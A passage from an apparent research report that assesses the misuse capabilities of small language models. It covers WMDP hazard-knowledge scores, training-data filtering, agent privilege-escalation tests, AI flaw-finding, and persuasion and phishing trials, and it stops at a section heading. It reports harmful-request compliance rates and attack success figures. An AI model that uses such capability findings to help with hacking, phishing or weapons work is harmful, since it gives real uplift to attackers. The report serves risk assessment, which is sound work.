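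The lowest scores in the table reflect a problem with the testing as well as a lack of knowledge. Without examples, FORGE-L got 13.1% and Darwin 16.0%, both far below what guessing would give. They probably often failed to answer in a form that the scoring program could read. Llama 4 Scout, which Herron and colleagues also tested, scored 31% on a simpler science test without examples and 97% with two. Two examples could have shown the model how to lay out an answer, but they couldn't have taught it that much science. With examples, FORGE-L and Darwin score close to 25% in chemistry, which is a fairer estimate of what they know.

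Reasoning before answering has a similar but smaller effect. It raises Qwen 3 8B's score by 7 points, to slightly above that of the 32-billion-parameter version without reasoning. This makes scores from different studies hard to compare. Reflection used the answer letter each model rated most probable immediately after the question, so the models could not reason first. Beam might therefore have scored higher under the Shanghai laboratory's method.

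Organisations also interpret similar scores in opposite ways. Reflection compared Beam with other open models, which scored up to 78.2%, and describes Beam's 62.4% as limited capability. Shanghai AI Lab compared its much smaller models with the two experts and presents their lower scores as a sign of widespread access to hazardous knowledge.

Scores also depend on the test. On 675 questions about toxicity and chemical safety from another test, ChemBench, the best model in the Shanghai study scored 48%, and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 30% and 39%. So the high WMDP scores do not mean that these models know dangerous chemicals thoroughly.

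Small models score higher in biology than in chemistry, and they come closer to large models. Llama 3.1 8B gets 71.6% on WMDP, Qwen 2.5 7B gets 73.5%, and Qwen 3 8B gets 78.6% with reasoning. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o4-mini, gets 87.7%. Small models' biology scores have also risen over time. Zephyr-7B, from late 2023, got 65.5% when Li and colleagues tested it on the original set of questions. But in chemistry, the three small general-purpose models score within 2 points of one another without reasoning, although their release dates span nine months.

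### Why size limits facts more than skills

A model has to store each fact separately, since knowing one compound's boiling point does not give you another's. With a skill, one method covers many cases. Anyone who has learned long multiplication, for example, can multiply numbers they have never seen before. A small model should therefore run out of room for facts sooner than for skills.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information language models can store. They invented large numbers of people, gave each a random birth date, home city, university and other details, and trained models from scratch on the resulting biographies. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits each one contained. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities, for example, takes about 16 bits. They checked how much of this information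 the models could reproduce.

Across many model sizes and designs, the answer was about 2 bits per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that gives

8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits, and 16 billion ÷ 8 = 2 billion bytes, or 2 GB.

That is enough for a billion of the invented birth dates. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. At that range, an 8-billion-parameter model would hold 2 to 4 GB.

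Real models probably store less than this. The models in the experiment reached 2 bits per parameter only after each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge from 100 exposures as they did without it. Quantizing each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but at 4 bits it fell to 0.7 bits per parameter, or about 0.7 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. A model that was not full to begin with, or a better method of compression, might lose less.

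The same experiments support counting total parameters instead of active ones. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but an ordinary model of the same total size had just 1.3 times its capacity.

Even 0.7 GB would hold far more than the answers to 408 chemistry questions. A small model is limited by competition for space, since its training text covers every subject and it mostly retains what appears often in that text. It should therefore retain common textbook chemistry and lose obscure details first. That would explain why small models do fairly well on WMDP but still score lower than larger ones, although nobody has tested this explanation on these questions.

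The Shanghai results fit the distinction between facts and skills. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B scores 97% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 74% for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fifty times as many parameters. On WMDP the larger model is still ahead, by 8 points in chemistry and 6 or 7 in biology. This suggests that better training has made up for small size more fully in mathematics than in factual recall, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the Qwen model is nine months newer and used reasoning.

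A search tool can make up for much of what a small model lacks in factual knowledge, because the model can look up missing details. This weakens any argument that a small model is safe because it stores too few facts. But a person without a model can search too, so any uplift has to come from the model's skill in using the results, such as choosing the right source or explaining a difficult passage.

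### How training data changes what a model knows

Comparisons between published models can't separate the effect of size from that of training data, because developers change both. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept the size fixed. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using the same design and the same amount of text (about 550 billion word fragments) for each. They trained one on ordinary data. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach the kind of biology WMDP covers.

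A program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model, which judged whether they really covered the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

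The model trained on ordinary data got about half of the WMDP biology questions right. The models trained on filtered data did far worse but showed no loss in unrelated abilities. Since all the models had the same size and design, the documents removed from the training data must account for the difference. A model of about 7 billion parameters can learn this material, but whether it does depends on the data its developer trains it on.

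The knowledge missing from the filtered models was also hard to restore, even when the researchers trained them further on 300 million word fragments of text about biological threats. Safeguards that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it failed more than ten times sooner.

Filtering removes dangerous information from what a model remembers, but the filtered models could still use that information when given it, for example by a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

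Chemistry may be harder to filter than biology. Li and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from finished models but left chemistry alone, because they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology, so its success may not carry over to chemistry, and filtering works only if developers choose to do it.

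### What a score says about misuse

The main objection to these tests is that answering questions is very different from helping someone carry out an attack. A model can pick the right option out of four without planning a sequence of steps, noticing what has gone wrong or recognising that a user has misunderstood. Much of what WMDP covers is also in textbooks. Li and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the steps an attack would need. Shanghai AI Lab notes that GPT-4 scored 60% to 75% on WMDP, while studies of a range of models found no significant uplift over the internet alone. The chemical planning trial by Gupta and colleagues did not confirm any uplift either.

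A second test in the Shanghai study, BioLP-Bench, shows how much knowledge and practical help can differ. Each question is an ordinary laboratory protocol into which researchers have inserted a mistake that would make the experiment fail. The model has to find the mistake without a list of options. Human experts find it 38.4% of the time.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | WMDP biology | BioLP-Bench |
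|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 73.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 71.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B, with reasoning | 8 | 78.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 85.1% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 685 | 84.4% | 11.4% |
| o4-mini | undisclosed | 87.7% | 45.1% |

On WMDP, the small models score 9 to 16 points below o4-mini, but on BioLP-Bench they find at most about a quarter as many mistakes. The WMDP scores alone would therefore greatly overstate how useful a small model might be to someone whose experiment keeps failing. Training seems to matter more than size here, because Qwen 3 8B does as well as two models at least fifty times larger. Small models could therefore improve at this task without getting bigger.

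How often a model complies with harmful requests is separate from how well it scores on knowledge tests. Herron and colleagues also gave their models harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. FORGE-L produced content that the test counted as harmful in 70% of cases, although it scored close to chance on questions about hazardous chemistry and biology. Someone who relied on its answers would probably have been misled. In the Shanghai study, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with almost identical chemistry scores refused between 4% and 93% of explicitly harmful chemistry questions.

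Because of these gaps, nobody can yet turn a test score into an estimate of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to link indicators such as test scores to expected harm from biological misuse, but found too little evidence to set a numerical limit. In August 2025 OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "high" level of biological and chemical capability defined in its safety policy, even when the company tried to make the model more capable. This is some evidence that smaller models of the same period also fell short of that level, but OpenAI was judging its own model against its own threshold.

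Defenders of question tests reply that a low score can still be useful. A model that lacks the basic facts is unlikely to guide anyone through a harder task, so a cheap test can show which models need no further study. This argument holds under three conditions. The model must have had a fair chance to answer, which FORGE-L and Darwin did not have when tested without examples. It must also actually lack the knowledge, because a developer can suppress knowledge that later training restores. Finally, the user must not be able to supply the missing facts through a search tool.

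WMDP scores cannot show that current small models would be of little help, because general-purpose models of 7 or 8 billion parameters have scored well above chance since at least 2024. Their low scores on BioLP-Bench are better evidence that they would be of little help in a laboratory. But the Shanghai laboratory made little effort to draw out the models' best performance, and the newest small model it tested dates from April 2025. The study has no comparable test of fault-finding for chemistry, so small models' practical value to someone attempting chemical work remains largely unmeasured.

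## Hacking tests on small models

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory work because a model connected to a command line can attempt the task itself, and a computer can check whether it succeeded. Several research teams have run such tests on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Their results are direct evidence of what small models can do, not just what they know.

The best evidence on small models comes from tests in which a model tries to take control of a practice computer. Tests of finding flaws in software have drawn more attention, but nearly all of them used larger models.

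### Taking control of a Linux machine

Many servers run the Linux operating system. An ordinary account on a Linux machine can read and change only some of its files, while the administrator's account, called root, can change anything. Attackers often start with an ordinary account, perhaps through a stolen password, and then look for a mistake in the machine's setup that lets them become root, a step called privilege escalation. The tests begin after the attacker has got in, so a model's skill at this step doesn't help someone who can't get in.

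Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, tested models on 12 practice machines, each with one deliberate mistake in its setup, such as careless permissions, weak or reused passwords, passwords left in readable files or badly protected scheduled jobs. Two professional testers had judged the selection representative. Each model worked as an agent, and each response, with any commands it contained, counted as one step. A run succeeded if the model became root within 20 steps, which a program confirmed by checking for a secret that only root could read. Each model had ten runs on every machine, always from a fresh copy, for a total of 120.

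| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Success within 20 steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 9.2% | 5–16% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 8 | 20.0% | 14–28% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 8 | 30.8% | 23–40% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 40.8% | 32–50% |
| Qwen3 14B, without reasoning | 14 | 27.5% | 20–36% |
| Qwen3 14B, with reasoning | 14 | 51.7% | 43–60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 80.8% | 73–87% |
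| Qwen3 4B, specially trained | 4 | 93.3% | 87–97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | undisclosed | 100% | 97–100% |

Among models without special training, size only loosely predicts performance on hacking tests. Qwen3 14B does better than Qwen3 8B when both reason before acting, but Qwen3 4B also beats Qwen3 8B, probably because it is newer (August 2025 rather than April 2025). Reasoning also matters a great deal. Without it, Qwen3 14B does slightly worse than Qwen3 8B does with it.

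Qwen3 4B's success rate depends heavily on how the user instructs it. In a repeat with 240 runs per version, it succeeded 42% of the time with detailed instructions and 22% with a bare statement of the task. A novice who doesn't know what to write might therefore succeed only about half as often. Raising the limit from 20 steps to 60 made less difference, increasing the success rate with detailed instructions only to 47.5%. DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger open model, went from 52.5% to 92.5% with 60 steps, so the 20-step limit had held it back much more than the small model.

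Narrow training mattered more than size. After training on this kind of task, the same 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 93.3% of runs, ahead of a general model nearly eight times as large. With a limit of five steps, it succeeded in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. Its weights take up 8 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on many laptops. The computing for the final version cost an estimated $121, not counting earlier experiments. Training the model took expertise and rented data-centre chips, but someone who uses the finished model needs neither.

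Normann and colleagues also estimate that each success costs about a fifth of a cent with the trained model and about 18 cents with Claude Opus 4.7. The difference matters to a company testing thousands of its own machines. A criminal can easily afford 18 cents to take over a server, so price would matter less for misuse, and the local model's main advantage there is still privacy.

The trained model's ability is narrow. It solved 11 of the 12 machines in all ten runs, but solved the other in only two. That machine has a kind of flaw that the researchers deliberately left out of the training. In each failed run, the model identified the flaw but kept repeating steps that didn't work. Gemma 4 31B solved the same machine in all ten runs with no special training, probably because it had more background knowledge. The trained model's 93.3% success rate therefore depends partly on which machines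 were in the test. If half of them had contained unfamiliar flaws, and the model had done equally badly on all of those, its rate would have been about 60%.

To avoid giving away the answers in training, the researchers kept the names, passwords and file locations of the test machines out of the training material and checked it for leaks. The intervals in the table show only how much the rates could vary by chance on these 12 machines, and a different dozen might give noticeably different rates for every model.

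### How this compares with existing tools

Earlier research using other methods on the same 12 machines gives a rough baseline. Traditional automated tools solved between 8% and 25% of them. One professional tester with seven years of experience, who had internet access and could use any tools, solved about 75%, spending roughly five minutes on each. With a hint for each machine, the tester's score rose to 91%.

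On these figures, an ordinary small model does about as well as existing tools or somewhat better, and the specially trained one does far better. But the time limits differed, and the human score comes from a single expert. No group of novices used the existing tools, so the gap between 25% and 93% doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice. It does suggest that a novice with the trained model could do much better at this one step than a novice with only the tools.

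The practice machines are also easier than real ones, which affects every entry in the table. Each contains a flaw, so the test can't show whether a model would waste hours on a well-kept server or wrongly report success. As in the retest of RAND's challenges with frontier agents, nobody was defending the machines, so a model could try one thing after another without setting off an alarm. On a monitored network, an alarm might end the attack within minutes.

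### How far hints and extra software take an ordinary model

Small models can also improve without special training. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) added software that made unmodified models think through each result before acting and gave them reference material to consult. Separately, they tried a one-line hint about where on the machine to look.

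They used the same 12 scenarios but scored them more generously. A model had up to 40 steps and three attempts, and a scenario counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Alone | With hints | With added software | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
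| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | not tested | not tested |

These percentages can't be compared with those of Normann and colleagues, because a success rate for single attempts differs from a best-of-three score. The latter counts a scenario as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 41% of single attempts would have a best-of-three score of 41% if it always solved the same scenarios, but about 79% (1 − 0.59³) if it had an equal chance at every scenario. With its best combination of added software, Llama 3.1 8B solved eight of the 12 scenarios at least once but succeeded in fewer than half of the 36 individual runs.

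The comparison within the table is fair, and the jump to 67% is large. Probst and colleagues report that earlier work found rates of 8% to 16% for small open models such as Llama 3 8B. With both hints and the added software, two small models matched GPT-4o with hints. Neither hints nor the software helped much alone. Without a hint, the models mostly failed to find the flaw, and no model, including GPT-4o, searched files for stored passwords. Without the software, the small models often couldn't act on the hint. Even the combination sometimes backfired. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B found the right weakness but didn't use it because it took the hint as a warning to stay away.

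How worrying the 67% is depends on where an attacker would get the hints. The researchers argue that widely used scanning tools produce similar information. That is plausible, but a scanner typically returns a long list of mostly useless leads, whereas every hint in the test pointed to the right place. Nobody has yet shown that a small model does as well with a scanner's output.

Specialised models don't always do better. WhiteRabbitNeo's developer had fine-tuned it on general cybersecurity, but with both kinds of help it scored lower than the two ordinary small models, although frequent timeouts may have prevented some successes. Practice at the particular task seems to have helped far more than general security knowledge.

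*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) also tested a model already tuned for security work, this time with 8 billion parameters, on the harder problem of getting into a machine from outside. The target was a standard teaching machine full of known weaknesses. In three runs the model attempted 55 tasks and completed six, or 10.9%. It succeeded on the same two services every time and failed on all the others. After a failure, it often proposed a slight variation of the same action.

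Even those six successes may not have depended on the model. The surrounding software had already scanned the target and ranked the openings, and You et al. acknowledge that a simple program working down the list might have done as well, though they did not test this. Guides to breaking into this teaching machine have been online for years, so the model may also have been recalling an answer.

You and colleagues argue that a 10% success rate could still be dangerous, because repeating the attempt costs almost nothing. The argument works only if the failures are random. A model with a 10% chance at each attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. But if it fails on the same services every time, repeated attempts at those services achieve nothing. An attacker could still try many machines and hope that some have an easy opening, but ordinary scanning programs already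 do that.

Even a much smaller model can handle simple hacking tasks under the right conditions. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on two short scripting tasks. In the most favourable set-up, the largest model almost always produced working code at least once in five attempts. Ability did not rise in proportion to size, and it also depended on how the researchers presented the task.

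### Recognising a flaw and finding one

A public dispute in April 2026 concerned a different ability, finding unknown flaws in software. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations, and described serious flaws the model had found. One had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years, and another in OpenBSD, a related system, for 27. The security company AISLE replied that much cheaper models could do much of the same analysis.

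Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test in which the company AISLE gave eight models only the function, or short unit of code, that contained the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE explained where the function's data came from and asked the models to assess the code. All eight found the flaw. The smallest was gpt-oss-20b, whose size AISLE gave as 3.6 billion active parameters.

The OpenBSD flaw was subtler, and the models differed sharply on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, AISLE gave gpt-oss-20b a C, and Qwen3 32B labeled the code secure. AISLE had also hinted in its instructions at what to look for. Fort acknowledges that the models would do no better, and probably worse, if they had to search a whole program without hints.

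In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the company Semgrep then tested the part AISLE had left out. It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability, eight times per model for each of the two flaws. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. In 80 runs, a model named the right function as its main finding three times, and none of those answers was complete. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the faulty FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs on that flaw, but only after pointing to something else.

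Semgrep also repeated the test with single functions, and those results largely support AISLE on FreeBSD. The three frontier models identified the flaw in all 24 runs and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven of eight, but DeepSeek R1 did much worse. So the two companies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Many models can recognise a fairly simple flaw when given the right piece of code, but finding that piece in a long file is much harder.

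AISLE and Semgrep each drew a conclusion that suits its business. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing security flaws, concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. Semgrep, which sells software that scans code using fixed rules, concluded that models work best when such software first narrows the search. Either conclusion could still be right, and both companies published detailed results that others can check.

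The bigger problem for this report is that no model in either test is known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters in total. The smallest of known size, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion, and the developers of several others don't disclose a size. AISLE's results are therefore weak evidence about models of 4 or 8 billion parameters. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of open models also used much larger ones.

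### False alarms when flaws are rare

After AISLE published its results, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. AISLE ran six of the models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the faulty code every time. On the repaired code, they were wrong in 12 of 18 runs, including all three by gpt-oss-20b. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time on both versions.

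A smoke alarm that never stops ringing will detect every fire, and it tells nobody anything. The same holds for gpt-oss-20b on this function, since it gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was there. How much false alarms matter in general depends on how rare flaws are. Let r be the share of functions that have a flaw, d the chance that the model flags a faulty function, and f the chance that it flags a sound one. Then

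share of reports that are real = d × r ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r)).

Take an invented program with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model that catches all ten.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 67%, as on the repaired code | 6,660 | 1 in 667 |
| 5% | about 500 | 1 in 51 |
| 1% | about 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 1 in 2 |

If checking a report takes an hour, checkers spend 51 hours for each real flaw they find at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 11 hours at 1%. Missing some flaws matters less than raising false alarms. If a model catches only half the flaws but has a 1% false-alarm rate, one in 21 of its reports describes a real flaw, compared with one in 51 for a model that catches every flaw but has a 5% false-alarm rate.

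The 67% rate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because a newly repaired function looks almost exactly like the faulty one and AISLE's question encouraged the models to look for problems. But even a much lower rate would make the real flaws hard to find among the false alarms.

Asking the model several times can help. Suppose it detects a flaw two times out of three and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Accepting anything it flags in at least one of three runs raises detection to 96%, but also raises the false-alarm rate to 14%. Accepting only what it flags in at least two runs gives 74% detection and cuts false alarms to 0.7%, which is a much better trade-off. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake in every run, a majority vote won't correct it.

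AISLE built a similar scanner. According to Fort in *System Over Model*, it has a cheap model summarise each file, look for flaws and then review its own findings over several rounds. Using this scanner, gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in the full 1,653-line file in two of three runs and correctly cleared the repaired file in all three. The same model had earlier failed all three times when given only the repaired function, so much of the problem lay in how AISLE had first used it. Semgrep's whole-file results likewise came from a single plain request, and the same models can do better with a better procedure.

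AISLE then ran the scanner over about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code with GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap hosted model of undisclosed size. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review. Staff checked the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with the help of coding assistants. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. Fort doesn't say how many were real, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate for this scan. The scanner reliably found only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption software OpenSSL.

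In an outside test, *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher writing as clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b. With Gemma, 30 findings passed every stage of review, but when the researcher read them against the code, only one was real. Gemma had dismissed the famous flaw early on, yet caught it in all 17 repeat scans of that file, which shows that a single run can mislead. The false alarms were harder to eliminate. An extra stage that tested whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to five, and even those needed checking by hand. The researcher sells a course on this kind of work, but has published the results of each run.

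A larger benchmark from AISLE, *HoF-Bench* (2026), covers 95 real flaws in eight software projects. A deliberately simple program running on non-frontier models rediscovered up to 65 of them (68%). The program was given the files to search, and AISLE's own AI system had discovered all 95 flaws, so the set leaves out whatever AI tends to miss. The open models in the study were again not small, with 21 billion to 284 billion total parameters, of which 3 to 13 billion were active.

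### A flaw finder with 7 billion parameters

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained a model of the size missing from these studies, 7 billion parameters, to find flaws in source code. On collections of short code samples, it scored higher than much larger general models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the Linux tests, training on one task also made up for a large difference in size.

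The study also compared the small model with existing tools, which AISLE and Semgrep did not do. Nie and colleagues used five real software projects to which the organisers of a US government competition had added flaws. CodeQL, a widely used rule-based code checker, found two flaws. AFL++ and other fuzzing tools found relatively few, despite having 24 hours for each entry point into the software. The small model, aided by a program that fetched related code, found more than CodeQL or the fuzzing tools and took less than an hour per project. It found somewhat fewer flaws than o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the same code-fetching program, but it raised fewer false alarms.

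That comparison favours the models, because a fuzzing tool had to make the program fail, whereas a model got credit for flagging any function that the official repair later changed. A model that flags many functions will score well by luck. In one project with 3,347 functions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834, or 55%. Flagging that many at random would have "found" 55% of the flaws whose repair touched one function and 80% of those whose repair touched two. The small model had the lowest false-alarm rate of the three, so luck probably explains less of its score. The hardware also favoured the small model, which ran on one of the most powerful data-centre chips of its generation, while each fuzzing tool ran on a single processor core.

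The strongest result is that the 7-billion-parameter model and its supporting software found 15 flaws in the current versions of five popular projects. The flaws were previously unknown, so no answers were available online. A model small enough for a laptop can therefore contribute to finding real flaws, at least after special training.

It's less clear who gains from this. False alarms trouble attackers less than defenders, because a defender has to deal with every report while an attacker needs only one real flaw. But the attacker still has to tell that flaw from the false alarms. A fuzzing tool proves that something is wrong by producing an input that crashes the program, whereas a model that only flags a function offers no such proof, and a novice has no good way to check whether it is right. A small model that finds flaws is therefore most useful to people who already know how to examine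 code, whether they work in defence or attack.

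## Experiments on the people who receive scams and persuasion

Experiments on fraud and persuasion recruit people to receive the messages, because the recipient decides whether a message works. A scammer doesn't need to be able to judge the model's output, whereas a model that finds software flaws is useful only to someone who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. Researchers prepare the messages, show them to the recruits, and count how many click a link, change their opinion or fail to notice a fake.

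These experiments compare a model's message with a template or with something a person wrote. They don't test whether an unskilled fraudster could have gotten the model to write the same message. That hardly matters for a single email, since asking for one takes no skill, but it matters more for some of the trials, which used automated systems that took researchers months to build.

### Model size and a single message

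The most direct evidence on size comes from politics. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and two were frontier models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. The open models all got the same general training in following instructions, so they differed mainly in size. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Participants read one of these messages, a human-written message, or nothing, and then said how much they agreed with the position the messages supported.

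A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. The line that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted was

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the size adds 1.26 × 0.69, or about 0.9 points, whether a model grows from 7 billion parameters to 14 billion or from 70 billion to 140 billion. A curve that flattens even faster fitted the data somewhat better. If it holds beyond the sizes tested, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion.

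Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than either frontier model. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which earlier research had shown to be persuasive. Puri describes models of this size as more persuasive than humans, which overstates the result. A gap between Qwen1.5-7B and the frontier models is still possible. Based on the fitted line, a model with 300 billion parameters, the size the researchers assumed for both frontier models, would score 4.7 points higher than a typical model with 7 billion. Qwen1.5-7B may be unusually good for its size, or 30 messages may have been too few to show the difference.

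To find out what the larger models did better, the researchers also checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that often failed these checks persuaded nobody, and after the researchers adjusted for the checks, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. This analysis was exploratory, and some other ability that grows with size could explain the pattern. But if passing these checks is what made larger models more persuasive, size matters mainly until a model can reliably write a coherent page on a given subject, and at least one 7-billion-parameter model seems to have reached that point by early 2024.

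However, small models may be harder to steer. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive on request.

### Persuasion in conversation

Many frauds take more than one message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models, six of which had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Conversations changed opinions more than a 200-word message from the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

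Size helped here too, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

Llama 3.1 8B, with only general training in conversation, moved opinions by about 6 points. The researchers then raised this to about 9, which matched or slightly exceeded the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that further training can make even tiny models that anyone can download as persuasive as the largest commercial systems.

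Fine-tuning the open models on persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. The improvement came from a second model, a version of GPT-4o, which compared at least 12 possible replies at every turn and picked the one it predicted would persuade most. So the experiment shows that a model with 8 billion parameters can write replies as persuasive as GPT-4o's if a much larger model selects them. It doesn't show that a small model can do this alone on a laptop, because it didn't test a small model as the selector. Even with the larger model's help, Llama 3.1 8B was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinions by almost 12 points.

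Among the models with identical training, the larger ones were also reliably more accurate. Fact-checks rated roughly 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's claims as inaccurate. Such errors would hurt an honest campaign, but they would matter to a scammer only if the victim noticed them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. A small model that could match a person in conversation might therefore still be much less persuasive than the best AI.

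### How far politics stands in for fraud

Changing someone's opinion is a much weaker test than defrauding them. A participant loses nothing by moving a few points along a scale, whereas a fraud victim hands over money or a password. The paid participants also had to read the message, while most people can delete a scam unread. Scammers also lie about who they are, and the political messages did not depend on such a lie.

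Average effects are also a poor guide to fraud. An average shift of 6 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. A fraudster needs only a few people to believe the story completely, and two models with the same average effect could differ greatly in how often that happens.

Basic competence probably matters for scam messages as it does for political ones. Both have to be legible, stay on their subject and ask for the right thing. If a 7-billion-parameter model can do this for an argument about the electoral college, it can very likely do it for a short business email. The political results are therefore fair evidence that small models can write usable scam text, but they don't measure how many people would fall for it.

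### Phishing trials

Phishing means sending messages that pose as legitimate to get people to click a link, reveal a password or install something. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient.

In an early trial, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues split 101 university volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). The published percentages imply the following counts.

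| Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic scam mail | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

Heiding and colleagues concluded that the automated emails performed on par with the experts'. With groups this small, the data also allow for a large difference:

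difference = 14/26 − 13/24 = −0.003

standard error = √(0.538 × 0.462 ÷ 26 + 0.542 × 0.458 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.141

95% interval = −0.003 ± 1.96 × 0.141 ≈ −0.28 to +0.27

The automated emails may have done anywhere from 28 percentage points worse than the experts' emails to 27 points better. Their lead over generic emails is much more certain, with an interval from about 20 to 65 points. The comparison with the experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the system wrote a separate one for each person.

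The trial can't show what small models do, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model at the time, wrote the emails and GPT-4o gathered information about the recipients. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the team says it also tried the open model Llama 3.1 but sent participants none of its emails, partly because 101 people were too few to compare models.

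*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on model-written phishing, cites an industry report for click rates of up to 54% in AI-enabled phishing operations and roughly 12% in traditional campaigns. Heiding's trial found the same percentages, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the report took them from there. If it did, a statistic about real crime is based on 17 clicks by university volunteers.

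### A field trial with open models

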